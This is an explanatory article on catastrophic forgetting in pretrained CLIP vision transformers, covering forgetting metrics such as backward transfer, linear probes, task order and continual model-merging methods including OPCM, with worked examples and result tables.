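# Forgetting in pretrained vision transformers as tasks are added, and the effect of model size

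## Vision transformers, pretraining and learning tasks in sequence

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's loss of accuracy on earlier tasks when it learns later ones. The term goes back to McCloskey and Cohen's *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (1989), in which a small network lost its ability to add one to a number after learning to add two. French's review *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (1999) credits both them and Ratcliff, who found the same effect in other types of network, with raising the problem.

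The networks of 1989 started from random weights. Most image classifiers now start from a model pretrained on millions of images and are then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller dataset for a particular task, such as reading traffic signs or telling makes of car apart. Pretraining reduces forgetting but does not eliminate it. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that pretrained networks forget less than networks that start from random weights, and that larger pretrained networks forget less than smaller ones. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Merging Models on the Fly Without Retraining*, combined up to twenty tasks in one model and also concluded that size helps. How far that conclusion holds depends on what counts as forgetting, because a model's average accuracy over all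 its tasks can fall either when it learns a task and later loses it or when it never fully learns the task.

### From patches to a prediction

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer, the standard architecture for processing text, to images with as few changes as possible. A ViT first cuts an image of H by W pixels into N = HW/P² square patches, each P pixels wide. Each patch has three colour values per pixel, and a single learned matrix converts these values into a vector of fixed length D, the "width" of the model. The model adds a learned position vector to each patch vector and puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence.

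The sequence then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. In the attention part, every vector takes in a weighted mixture of all the others. The network computes these weights anew for each image, so a patch showing a wheel can draw on a patch showing a windscreen. In the other part, a small two-layer network processes each vector separately. After the last layer, the class token's vector represents the whole image. A classifier, or "head", turns this vector into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction.

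In a model's name, the letter gives the size class (B for Base, L for Large) and the number gives the patch width in pixels. The experiments on forgetting repeatedly use three models from *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), all of which take images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Model | Layers | Width | Attention heads | Patches per image | Parameters, image encoder | Operations, whole model |
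|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 12 | 768 | 12 | 49 | 87.85 million | 14.78 billion |
| ViT-B/16 | 12 | 768 | 12 | 196 | 86.19 million | 41.09 billion |
| ViT-L/14 | 24 | 1024 | 16 | 256 | 303.97 million | 175.33 billion |

The parameter counts come from *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025). The operation counts, which include the text encoder that accompanies each image encoder, come from *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026).

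ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are the same network except for how they divide the image into patches, so the three models in the table do not represent three different sizes. ViT-B/32 has slightly more parameters, because the matrix that converts a patch into a vector needs 32 × 32 × 3 × 768 entries (about 2.36 million) for its larger patches and a quarter of that for the smaller ones. ViT-B/16 has a longer list of position vectors, which reduces the difference to 1.66 million. It also processes the image in finer detail, with four times as many patches and nearly three times as many operations. If ViT-B/16 forgets less than ViT-B/32, the number of weights cannot be the reason.

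Of the three models, only ViT-L/14 is substantially larger, with 3.5 times the parameters of ViT-B/16. The models therefore allow only one comparison between clearly different sizes, and depth, width and patch size all change in that comparison. The meaning of "large" also varies between studies. The biggest vision transformer that Ramasesh and colleagues tested is a ViT-B with 86.7 million parameters, about the size of the two smaller models here.

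### Pretraining on labels and on captions

The older way to pretrain an image model uses labelled images. ImageNet-21k, a public collection, holds 14 million images in about 21,000 classes, and training raises the score of the correct class for each image. Those classes seldom match the ones a user needs, so fine-tuning starts by replacing the pretrained head with a new one that has an output for each class of the new task. Dosovitskiy and colleagues start all the new head's weights at zero. A model with a new head has no meaningful accuracy on a task until it has trained on it.

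They also found that larger models did better only with enough pretraining data, so any claim about model size depends partly on that data. After pretraining on the 1.3 million images of the smaller ImageNet, ViT-Large did worse than ViT-Base. With ImageNet-21k the two performed about equally, and the full benefit of the larger models appeared only with JFT, an internal Google collection of 303 million images.

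The three models in the table belong to the CLIP family, which is trained on captions instead of labels. Radford and colleagues collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and used them to train an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder outputs a vector. A batch of N pairs has N² possible combinations of an image and a text. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of the N true pairs and lowers it for the other N² − N. The batches contained 32,768 pairs, so each image had one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones.

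The trained CLIP model can classify images for a task it has never trained on. The user writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a" followed by the class name, and the text encoder turns the texts into vectors t₁ to t_K. For an image x with image vector f(x), CLIP predicts the class k with the highest cos(f(x), t_k). CLIP's accuracy with this method is called its zero-shot accuracy.

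Zero-shot accuracy varies widely between tasks. Tang and colleagues measured ViT-B/32 at 97.1% on STL10 (everyday objects), 45.0% on EuroSAT (satellite images), 32.5% on GTSRB (German traffic signs) and 10.0% on KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), which has ten classes, so 10.0% is no better than guessing. Separate fine-tuning on each task raises these figures to 97.5%, 99.1%, 98.9% and 98.2%. Fine-tuning therefore adds little on STL10 that could later be forgotten, but it accounts for nearly all of the model's accuracy on KMNIST. An average over twenty tasks includes both kinds. Mean zero-shot accuracy over the twenty tasks is also higher for bigger models, at 55.6% for ViT-B/32, 59.8% for ViT-B/16 and 65.6% for ViT-L/14.

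The text vectors t₁ to t_K also serve as the weights of a linear classifier, and they depend only on the class names and the text encoder. If the text encoder stays frozen, each task's classifier stays the same however many tasks follow. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned only the image encoder and used the same text-based classifier for a task before, during and after training, citing earlier work in which freezing the classifier did not reduce accuracy. This makes the experiments easier to interpret, because any accuracy the model loses on an earlier task must come from its image vectors moving away from the text vectors they used to match.

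### Why a new task can damage an old one

Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error on the current examples. While the model trains on a new task, those examples all come from the new task, so the error on the old task doesn't affect how the weights change.

Two tasks that share a single weight w are enough to show forgetting. Suppose the pretrained value is w = 0, the error on task A is (w − 1)² and the error on task B is (w + 1)². Both errors start at 1. Training on A moves w to 1 and brings A's error to 0. When training on B begins, the gradient of B's error is 2(w + 1) = 4, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves w from 1 to 0.6. B's error drops from 4 to 2.56, and A's error rises from 0 to 0.16. The steps continue until w = −1, where B's error is 0 and A's is 4, four times its value before training on either task.

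No value of a single weight w suits both tasks, but adding a second weight v can make a solution possible. Let the error on A be (w + v − 1)², and leave B's error as it was. Setting w = −1 and v = 2 would now solve both tasks perfectly. Training on A from zero moves the two weights equally, to 0.5 each. Training on B then moves w to −1 and leaves v unchanged, since B's error does not depend on v, and A's error rises to 2.25. The extra weight has reduced the damage, but sequential training has still missed the solution to both tasks. Similarly, even when a large network has room for all the tasks, training on them in sequence may not find weights that suit them all.

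The damage also depends on how steeply the old task's error rises as the weights move away from where training on that task left them. If A's error in the one-weight case were (w − 1)²/4, the same first step on B would raise A's error by 0.04 instead of 0.16. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (Mehta, Patil and colleagues, 2023) explains the benefit of pretraining in a similar way. In its measurements, models that start from pretrained weights settle in wider, flatter regions of low error, where later changes to the weights do less harm.

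### Two ways of adding tasks

Freezing the pretrained network and training only a new head for each task would avoid forgetting altogether. Mehta and colleagues point out that fine-tuning the weights is more common because it is typically more accurate, but that it exposes the model to forgetting.

Sequential fine-tuning is the direct approach. The model trains on one task at a time, starting each new task from the weights produced by the previous one. Tang and colleagues trained on each task for 4,000 steps with batches of 128 images. Starting from the earlier weights may help if the tasks are related, but training on a new task can also overwrite what the model learned before.

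Continual merging fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained model on each task alone and merges the copies into a single model one at a time, by averaging their weights or by more elaborate rules. Most of these rules use task vectors, which are the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights. Each step requires only the current merged model, the newly fine-tuned copy and sometimes the pretrained weights, so storage does not grow with the number of tasks, and the old training images are not needed. Ordinary merging combines all the copies at once, so it has to hold them all in memory.

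Sequential fine-tuning and merging fail differently in the one-weight example. Sequential fine-tuning ends at w = −1, with B learned perfectly and A ruined. Merging averages the separate copies, w = 1 and w = −1, to get w = 0. A's error rises from 0 to 1 when B's copy is added, which is forgetting. B's error is also 1 in the merged model, although it was 0 in B's own copy. Backward transfer, the usual measure of forgetting, includes A's loss but not B's, because B's error has not risen since B was added to the merged model.

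### Whether the model knows the task at test time

The accuracy one can expect depends a good deal on whether the model is given the task each test image belongs to. In the CLIP experiments, each test set has its own head built from text, so the model compares a photograph of a house number only with the ten digits, and not also with the 397 scene categories of SUN397. Mehta and colleagues likewise provide a task label with every test image, because the same input can have different correct answers in different tasks.

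This setting is easier because the model cannot mistake an image from one task for a class from another. Its accuracies are therefore little guide to how well a single classifier would perform when choosing among all the classes at once. Such a classifier would be awkward to define for collections like the CLIP one, because MNIST and SVHN both consist of the digits zero to nine.

Ramasesh and colleagues mostly use a separate head per task too, but in one experiment the model has a single head and receives no information about the task. The classes stay the same across tasks, but the kinds of images in them change. For example, "aquatic mammals" might include beavers and dolphins in the first task, and otters and whales in the second.

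## How backward transfer is computed and what it can hide

Researchers who study forgetting usually test the model on all the tasks after it learns each new one. They record the results in an accuracy matrix R, where R(j,i) is the accuracy on task i after training on task j. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) proposed this matrix and two summary measures, average accuracy (ACC) and backward transfer (BWT), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*.

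| Accuracy, % | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 90 | | |
| After task 2 | 93 | 88 | |
| After task 3 | 80 | 84 | 92 |

Each column tracks the accuracy on one task over time. The diagonal (90, 88, 92) shows the accuracy on each task right after the model trained on it, and the bottom row shows the final accuracies. The empty cells are for tasks the model has not yet trained on. CLIP would have meaningful accuracies there too, but ACC and BWT do not use them.

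ACC is the mean of the bottom row. With T tasks,

ACC = [R(T,1) + … + R(T,T)] / T = (80 + 84 + 92) / 3 = 85.3.

BWT is the mean change between the diagonal and the bottom row. It leaves out the last task, which nothing follows:

BWT = [sum over i from 1 to T−1 of (R(T,i) − R(i,i))] / (T−1) = [(80 − 90) + (84 − 88)] / 2 = −7.

The model has lost an average of seven points on earlier tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato recommend using BWT to choose between models with similar ACC. They don't propose ranking models by BWT alone, and there are good reasons not to.

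### Other measures on the same matrix

Accuracy on task 1 rises from 90 to 93 before falling to 80, but BWT compares only the 90 with the 80. To count the temporary gain, Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, subtract the final accuracy from the highest accuracy at any earlier stage. Their figure is never smaller than BWT with its sign reversed because, as *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) points out, the highest accuracy cannot be lower than the accuracy right after the task was added.

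The number of points a model loses also depends on its accuracy before the drop. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) compare a model that falls from 100% to 80% with one that falls from 40% to 30%. The first loses twice as many points but a smaller share of its accuracy, a fifth rather than a quarter. They therefore divide each drop from peak accuracy by the peak, which lets them compare networks of different widths and accuracies. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) instead measures the drop since a task was added and divides it by the accuracy at that point, which gives a lower figure than the peak-based measure on the same matrix.

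Robotics papers often report NBT. *LIBERO* (2023), a benchmark of robot manipulation tasks, defines it with the opposite sign to backward transfer, so positive values mean forgetting. For each task, NBT averages the drop in performance over all later stages instead of using only the last one. Early drops therefore count even if the robot recovers the skill, and a late collapse counts for less. The final task has no later stage, so *RIFAR* (2026) leaves it out of the overall mean and divides by one less than the number of tasks, whereas *LIBERO* divides by the full number. NBT stands for "normalized backward transfer" in *RIFAR* and "negative backward transfer" in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026).

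Papers that report "BWT" may also calculate it differently. *Unforgettable Lessons from Forgettable Images* (2024) uses the name for an average over every pair of an earlier task and a later stage, which nearly halves the apparent forgetting on the three-task matrix.

| Measure | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWT | 80 − 90 = −10 | 84 − 88 = −4 | −7 |
| BWT over all later stages | +3 and −10 | −4 | −3.7 |
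| Peak-based forgetting | 93 − 80 = 13 | 88 − 84 = 4 | 8.5 |
| Drop relative to the peak | 13/93 = 14.0% | 4/88 = 4.5% | 9.3% |
| Drop relative to accuracy when added | 10/90 = 11.1% | 4/88 = 4.5% | 7.8% |
| NBT | (−3 + 10)/2 = 3.5 | 4 | 3.75 (2.5 if task 3 counts as zero) |

### Splitting the gap to the ceiling

BWT has one advantage over the alternatives, which is that it fits into an exact account of the final accuracy. For every task, the final accuracy equals the accuracy when the task joined plus whatever changed afterwards:

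R(T,i) = R(i,i) + [R(T,i) − R(i,i)].

Now add this up over all T tasks. The change for the last task is zero, since R(T,T) is both its first and its final entry, so the changes sum to (T−1) × BWT. Dividing by T gives

ACC = mean of R(i,i) + ((T−1)/T) × BWT.

In the example the diagonal averages 90, and 90 + (2/3) × (−7) = 85.3, as before.

The ceiling C is the mean accuracy of separate models, each fine-tuned on one task only. Subtracting both sides of the equation from C splits the distance between the ceiling and the final model into two parts:

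C − ACC = [C − mean of R(i,i)] + ((T−1)/T) × (−BWT).

The bracketed term is the intake shortfall, which is how far the model's accuracy fell below the ceiling even when its tasks were new, and the other term is forgetting. If the ceiling in the example were 94, the 8.7-point gap would be 4 points of shortfall and 4.7 points of forgetting. With twenty tasks, (T−1)/T is 0.95, so the forgetting term is almost equal to BWT with its sign reversed.

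Either part can be negative, because training on earlier tasks may help the model outperform a separate model on a new task, and later tasks may improve performance on earlier ones. The forgetting term is a net figure, so gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. The equation does not hold if peak-based forgetting or NBT replaces BWT.

Chaudhry and colleagues defined an earlier measure similar to the intake shortfall, which they call intransigence. They compare accuracy on a new task with that of a reference model trained jointly on all the data so far, whereas the ceiling here comes from separate models. They expected that a method that holds the old tasks firmly in place would forget less but learn new tasks less well.

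The split also makes older results easier to read. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a small network on twenty tasks in sequence, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. ACC was 53% and BWT was −8 points after one pass through each task's data, compared with 43% and −40 points after five passes. The equation implies that mean accuracy on a task right after training on it was about 61% with one pass and 81% with five. With more passes, the network learned each task much better but then forgot far more of it.

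### Good BWT from a model that learns little

A second invented model has accuracies of 60, 62 and 64 right after learning each of its three tasks, and 61, 62 and 64 at the end. Its BWT is (1 + 0)/2 = +0.5, which looks much better than the first model's −7, but its ACC is 62.3, which is 23 points worse. Against the same ceiling of 94, its intake shortfall is 32 points and its forgetting is −0.3. BWT misses the shortfall because it measures only how accuracy on a task changes after the model has learned it.

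Real experiments show the same pattern. In the rotated-digit experiment, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also gave each task its own small network. Later tasks did not change these networks, so they could not forget, and their BWT was zero. Their ACC after one pass was only 56%. *Active Continual Learning with Metaplastic Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that had become too rigid to learn, with BWT close to zero and accuracy on handwritten digits close to chance.

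*Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper, calls this a floor effect. It proposes measuring forgetting only on tasks the model learned to a set standard, expressing each drop as a share of the accuracy reached, and reporting how many tasks met the standard. Without that last figure, a method could still look good by learning one easy task and retaining it.

Positive BWT can also reflect real improvement on old tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method stores some examples from each old task and adjusts any update that would raise the error on them, but allows updates that lower it. On the rotated digits, it reached an ACC of 86% and a BWT of +5 points with one pass per task. The tasks were closely related, so training on one angle helped with others, and the high ACC rules out the explanation that the network had little accuracy to lose. With five passes per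 task, ACC rose to 89% but BWT fell to −2 points.

Merging can also produce positive BWT. In the earlier one-weight example, the fine-tuned copies for tasks A and B were w = 1 and w = −1. Suppose a third task, C, has the same error as B, (w + 1)², so its copy is also w = −1. Averaging the copies in the order A, B, C moves the merged weight from 1 to 0 and then to −1/3. B's error falls from 1 when its copy is added to 0.44 when C's is added, because C's copy moves the average toward B's. This counts as positive backward transfer, even though the merged model still does worse on B than B's own copy, which had no error. The positive BWT of some merged CLIP models could likewise be a partial recovery of performance lost in merging.

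### The order of the tasks

The same three copies show how much BWT depends on order. If they join in the order B, C, A instead of A, B, C, the final average is still −1/3, so the final model is identical and its mean error is still 0.89. But the part of the error from intake rises from 0.48 to 0.59, and the part from forgetting falls from 0.41 to 0.30. The order B, C, A therefore gets a better BWT for the same final model.

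Under many merging rules, the final weights also depend on the task order. Tang and colleagues note that each step builds on the previous merged model, so swapping two tasks generally changes the result. They start with the first fine-tuned copy, unaltered. The first task therefore loses no accuracy when it is added, and all of its fine-tuned accuracy can be lost later. Later tasks can lose some accuracy as soon as they are added, because they are merged with weights tuned for earlier tasks.

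In sequential training, the starting task can matter more than the training method. In *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast the movements of road users on four kinds of road layout. They ran four training methods through all 24 possible task orders, three times each. Order explained between 65% and 91% of the variation in backward transfer and in the error on each task when it was the current one. The choice of first task accounted for at least 90% of this effect. The smallest dataset was too small for a network with random weights to learn from. When it came first, its initial error was high and later training reduced it, which counted as very favourable backward transfer. For one of their error measures, the method with the best backward transfer was not the one with the lowest final error.

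A pretrained model should be less exposed to this problem because it has already been trained. But task order still matters in pretrained language models. *GRID* (2025), which adapts such models by training short learned prompts, found the least negative BWT when hard tasks preceded easy ones, and more forgetting in the reverse order. A comparison of model sizes therefore needs the same task orders for every size, preferably several.

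### One ruined task, and the level of chance

Suppose a model learns twenty tasks, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 10% on one of them but doesn't change on the others. Its BWT is −85/19, or about −4.5. A model that loses about 4.5 points on each of its first nineteen tasks has the same BWT. The two models are very different for someone who needs the forgotten task, but a reader can tell them apart only from the separate columns of the matrix.

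*Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) points out that ACC also doesn't measure accuracy between the end of one task and the end of the next. Accuracy on an old task may drop sharply and recover in that time, which matters if the model is in use while it trains. The paper proposes testing the model throughout training and recording the lowest accuracy on each old task.

How far accuracy on a task can fall depends on the number of classes. Guessing gives 50% on a two-class task and 10% on a ten-class task, so a model that completely forgets a two-class task may lose fewer than 50 points. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for this by assuming that the model either has learned an answer or guesses evenly among k options. With accuracy a, the share of answers it has learned is (k × a − 1)/(k − 1).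 An accuracy of 75% therefore means the model has learned 50% of the answers on a two-class task, or 72% on a ten-class task.

For a pretrained model, chance is not the natural starting point, because the model may do well on a task before training on it. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, divide the drop by the accuracy gained in training on the task:

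relative forgetting = (accuracy just after training − accuracy now) / (accuracy just after training − accuracy just before).

In the CLIP figures for ViT-B/32, fine-tuning adds 54.1 points on EuroSAT, so a later drop of 5 points would be 9% of the gain. On STL10 it adds only 0.4 points, so the same drop would be more than twelve times the gain. A ratio of drop to gain above one means that the model is worse at the task than before it trained on it, so it has also lost some of its pretrained ability. Averaging the ratio over tasks is of little use, though, because a single task with a tiny gain can dominate the average.

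### Counting forgetting example by example

Accuracy on a task is an average over test examples, so gains on some images can offset losses on others. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly right after learning a task and 840 after the last task. It may have lost 60 images and gained none, or lost 130 and gained 70. In both cases, the task contributes −6 points to the BWT average.

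Harmon and colleagues measure forgetting and backward transfer separately. Forgetting is the share of test questions that a language model answers correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards, and backward transfer is the share that changes from incorrect to correct. They argue that learning one fact does not make up for forgetting another. But guesses can also change between right and wrong. Two unrelated models that guess at random between two options will show 25% "forgetting", because the first is right and the second wrong a quarter of the time.

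To correct for this, they subtract the number of flips expected from luck. As a share of all questions, this is (1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − b), where a is the accuracy before, b is the accuracy after, and k is the number of options. With four options and an accuracy of 70% both times, this is 0.3/3 × 0.3, or 3% of the questions. The correction assumes that guesses are evenly spread across the options and that those made before and after are independent. Image classifiers tend to confuse classes that look alike, so the correction would be only rough for them.

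*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) uses the same paired answers but divides the losses by the number of answers that were initially right. For the 1,000 images above, this gives 6.7% in one case and 14.4% in the other. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks the success rate on each question across a series of saved versions of the model and adds up all the rises and all the falls. If the rate goes from 90% to 80% and back to 90%, this method counts ten points of loss and ten of recovery, whereas comparing only the start and end shows no change.

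This kind of counting began within single tasks, when Toneva and colleagues measured how often the model's prediction for each training image switches from right to wrong during ordinary training. *Data Pruning* (2026) uses this count to judge which images can be removed from a training set. *The Gentle Collapse* (2026) instead tracks the probabilities the classifier assigns to each class. The probability of the correct class can fall for a long time before another class overtakes it, so these measures change gradually while accuracy changes abruptly.

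### What linear probes add

Accuracy on an old task can collapse because the network has lost the information that separates the classes, or because the classifier no longer matches the features it receives. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari, Asadi and colleagues, 2022) gives an extreme example of the second cause, in which the order of the features is shuffled before they reach the classifier. The predictions become useless, although the features still contain the same information.

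A linear probe separates the two possibilities. Researchers freeze the network, train a new linear classifier on its features using the old task's training data, and measure the classifier's accuracy on that task's test data. Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, on half the classes of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and then on the other half. The network's accuracy on the first half fell from about 85% to 64%, but the probe's accuracy fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%.

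Whether larger networks appear to forget less can depend on the measure. Davari and colleagues trained a ResNet and another four times as wide on a sequence of ten tasks. The original classifiers ended with 20.8% and 21.2% accuracy on the first task, which suggests that width made no difference, but probes of the features reached 64.8% and 70.5%. These networks were not pretrained, so the result does not carry over directly to CLIP, but it shows that a size effect may exist in the features without appearing in ordinary accuracy.

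High probe accuracy does not prove that the network has remembered the task. Hess and colleagues point out that features learned on other tasks may separate the classes well, so the probe may have scored highly before the network trained on the task. They trained a network on nineteen tasks of five classes each and measured how much of the gain from training on each task survived. Except on the first few tasks, the probe lost almost all of the gain, as the original classifier did.

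They then repeated the sequence with one task left out. At the end, a probe for that task did almost as well on this network as on the one trained on every task, so most of what looked like memory of the task had come from training on the others. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) reproduced the main pattern on another dataset, where probe accuracy quickly returned to its level before training on the task.

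More recently, *Lost or Hidden?* (Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) examined individual features using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's features down into many components that each respond to a recurring visual pattern. After training on new tasks, many of the components for an old task no longer responded. A linear correction fitted on the old task's data brought back a large share of them, though somewhat less reliably as more tasks followed. This fits with Hess and colleagues' result if much of what the correction recovers is general visual information that several tasks share, but Filus and colleagues did not run the test of leaving a task out.

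In the CLIP experiments, where the text-based classifier stays fixed, a probe could show whether the classes are still separable after the image vectors have moved. Its result would have to be compared with that of a probe on the original pretrained model, whose features already separate many of the classes. Recovering accuracy with a probe also requires labelled images from the old task, which users of the merged model may not have.

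## Merging twenty tasks into one CLIP model: how accuracy falls

Tang and colleagues merged up to twenty fine-tuned copies of ViT-B/32 into one model, adding one copy at a time. With every merging rule they used, the final model was much less accurate than the separate copies. Most of that loss occurred when each task was added, and the rest came later.

### The datasets and the fine-tuned copies

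The copies trained with the same frozen text-based classifiers and number of steps per dataset (4,000) as sequential fine-tuning. The learning rate peaked at 0.00001. The datasets form three nested sets, and each accuracy below is an average over all the datasets in a set.

| Set | Datasets it adds | Zero-shot, % | Ceiling, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks | SUN397 (scenes), Cars, RESISC45 and EuroSAT (land seen from above), SVHN (house numbers), GTSRB (traffic signs), MNIST (handwritten digits), DTD (textures) | 48.1 | 90.4 |
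| 14 tasks | Flowers102, PCAM (tissue samples), FER2013 (facial expressions), OxfordIIITPet, STL10, CIFAR100 | 56.9 | 89.3 |
| 20 tasks | CIFAR10, Food101, FashionMNIST, EMNIST (handwritten characters), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), RenderedSST2 (film-review sentences shown as images) | 55.6 | 89.8 |

Tang and colleagues merged each set in ten random orders and averaged the results.

### Averaging, task arithmetic and Ties-Merging

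Weight averaging keeps a running mean of the fine-tuned copies. After T tasks, the merged weights equal the pretrained weights plus 1/T times the sum of the task vectors.

Continual task arithmetic adds each new task vector to the merged model, multiplied by a fixed number λ. Tang and colleagues tried values of λ from 0.1 to 1.0 and kept the one with the highest average accuracy, which was 0.3 for eight tasks and 0.1 for the two larger sets. Averaging gives the same final model as task arithmetic with λ = 1/T, where T is the number of tasks. With twenty tasks, averaging (λ = 0.05) reaches 61.1% accuracy, compared with 60.6% for λ = 0.1. The best λ for twenty tasks was therefore probably below 0.1, the smallest value they tried.

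Before adding task vectors, Ties-Merging drops the smallest changes and, where two vectors change a weight in opposite directions, keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. The continual version applies this method to the existing merged update and the new task vector, and scales the result by the same λ as task arithmetic.

### How OPCM works

Tang and colleagues' own method is orthogonal projection-based continual merging (OPCM). It removes from each new task vector some of the parts that overlap with the update already in the merged model. For each weight matrix in the network's linear layers, the procedure is as follows:

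1. Subtract the pretrained matrix from the current merged matrix to get the merged update M, and compute its singular value decomposition, M = UΣVᵀ. This splits M into patterns, each of which links one input direction (a column of V) to one output direction (a column of U). The singular values in Σ are the strengths of the patterns, in descending order.
2. Find the smallest number r of patterns whose strengths add up to at least a fraction α of the total. The main experiments use α = 0.5.
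3. Express the new task's update D in the same directions, as P = UᵀDV.
4. Set the diagonal of P to zero, along with entries that belong to the strongest directions.
5. Convert P back into an ordinary matrix, D′ = UPVᵀ, add it to the earlier updates and rescale the sum.

The published descriptions of step 4 differ. The paper's formula keeps an entry only if its row and column numbers are both at least r. The version in the documentation for the paper's software, *OPCM (Orthogonal Projection for Continual Merging)*, removes only the block where both are at most r, which usually discards less.

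As a two-by-two example of the projection, let M have 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let D have 2s on its diagonal and 1s elsewhere. The directions of M are the two axes, so P = D. The strongest direction makes up three quarters of the total strength, so r = 1. Step 4 then removes the two 2s, leaving D′ with only the two 1s. The products of matching entries in M and D′ now sum to zero, which means the two updates are orthogonal. Removing the diagonal is enough to guarantee this. Any other deletions in Step 4 are an extra precaution, and α controls how many there are.

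The rescaling keeps the merged update about as long as an average task vector. The factor λₜ starts at 1, and at step t it is

λₜ = length of (λₜ₋₁M + D′) / average length of the task vectors so far,

where a vector's squared length is the sum of its squared entries. The new merged update is (λₜ₋₁M + D′)/λₜ. In the example, M and D both have a squared length of 10, but D′ has only 2, so λ₂ = √(12/10), or about 1.10. If the two updates had been orthogonal from the start and the projection had removed nothing, λ₂ would have been √(20/10) = √2.

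The sum of t orthogonal vectors of equal length is √t times as long as each vector. Tang and colleagues found that the measured factor follows √t closely, which suggests that the projection shortens real task vectors far less than it shortens D here. The method rescales biases and other parameters outside the weight matrices in the same way, but does not project them. The best values of α were between about 0.4 and 0.6 for all three sets of tasks.

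### The case for orthogonal updates

When λₜ = √t, the merged matrix is never further from the pretrained one than the most distant of the fine-tuned copies. The proof rests on Pythagoras' theorem. Because D′ is orthogonal to M, the new squared distance is

(t − 1)/t × (squared length of M) + 1/t × (squared length of D′).

This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two squared lengths. Tang and colleagues present the bound as a safeguard against drift that could cause forgetting. But a copy fine-tuned only on traffic signs also satisfies the bound, even though it may no longer recognise flowers.

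Their argument about interference starts from the slope of the loss, the error measure that training reduces. Near the pretrained weights, an update u changes the loss on task i by roughly the inner product of u with the gradient of that loss. Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient, so the task vector τᵢ points roughly opposite to it. Other tasks' updates therefore change the loss on task i roughly in proportion to their inner product with τᵢ. If that inner product is zero, they leave the loss unchanged to a first approximation.

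By the same reasoning, an update that points partly in the direction of τᵢ should lower the loss on task i. Making updates orthogonal therefore removes any help that related tasks might give each other, as well as the harm. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly object in *Null-Space Filtering for Data-Free Continual Model Merging* that projection makes it harder to take in a new task when task vectors are correlated. In Tang and colleagues' measurements, most pairs of task vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.01 to 0.05, but those for the handwriting and digit datasets are more alike.

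The argument also ignores curvature, which matters once the weights have moved some distance. *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (Phan, Cha and colleagues, 2025) instead approximates the loss around each fine-tuned copy. The slope there is close to zero, so the first-order term is negligible and the extra loss depends on the squared distance from the copy, weighted by curvature. If the curvature were the same in every direction, plain averaging would be the best rule.

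The CLIP results do not fit that simple case. If twenty orthogonal task vectors of length 1 are each added at strength s, the squared distance from the merged model to any one fine-tuned copy is (1 − s)² + 19s². This distance is 0.95 for averaging, 1 for the pretrained model and about 1.55 for OPCM. OPCM is still the most accurate of the three, so some directions in weight space must matter much more than others.

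### Accuracy lost on entry and accuracy lost later

The table shows the ViT-B/32 results. ACC and BWT come from Tang and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from these two and the ceilings, using the equation in the previous section.

| Rule | Tasks | ACC | BWT | Accuracy when added | Intake shortfall | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 8 | 66.3 | −11.5 | 76.4 | 14.0 | 10.1 |
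| | 14 | 65.4 | −8.0 | 72.8 | 16.5 | 7.4 |
| | 20 | 61.1 | −7.1 | 67.8 | 22.0 | 6.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 8 | 67.5 | −9.6 | 75.9 | 14.5 | 8.4 |
| | 14 | 66.5 | −1.3 | 67.7 | 21.6 | 1.2 |
| | 20 | 60.6 | −3.4 | 63.8 | 26.0 | 3.2 |
| Ties-Merging | 8 | 49.0 | −15.3 | 62.4 | 28.0 | 13.4 |
| | 14 | 66.2 | +1.9 | 64.4 | 24.9 | −1.8 |
| | 20 | 59.9 | −1.5 | 61.3 | 28.5 | 1.4 |
| OPCM | 8 | 75.5 | −6.3 | 81.0 | 9.4 | 5.5 |
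| | 14 | 71.9 | −6.0 | 77.5 | 11.8 | 5.6 |
| | 20 | 65.7 | −7.8 | 73.1 | 16.7 | 7.4 |

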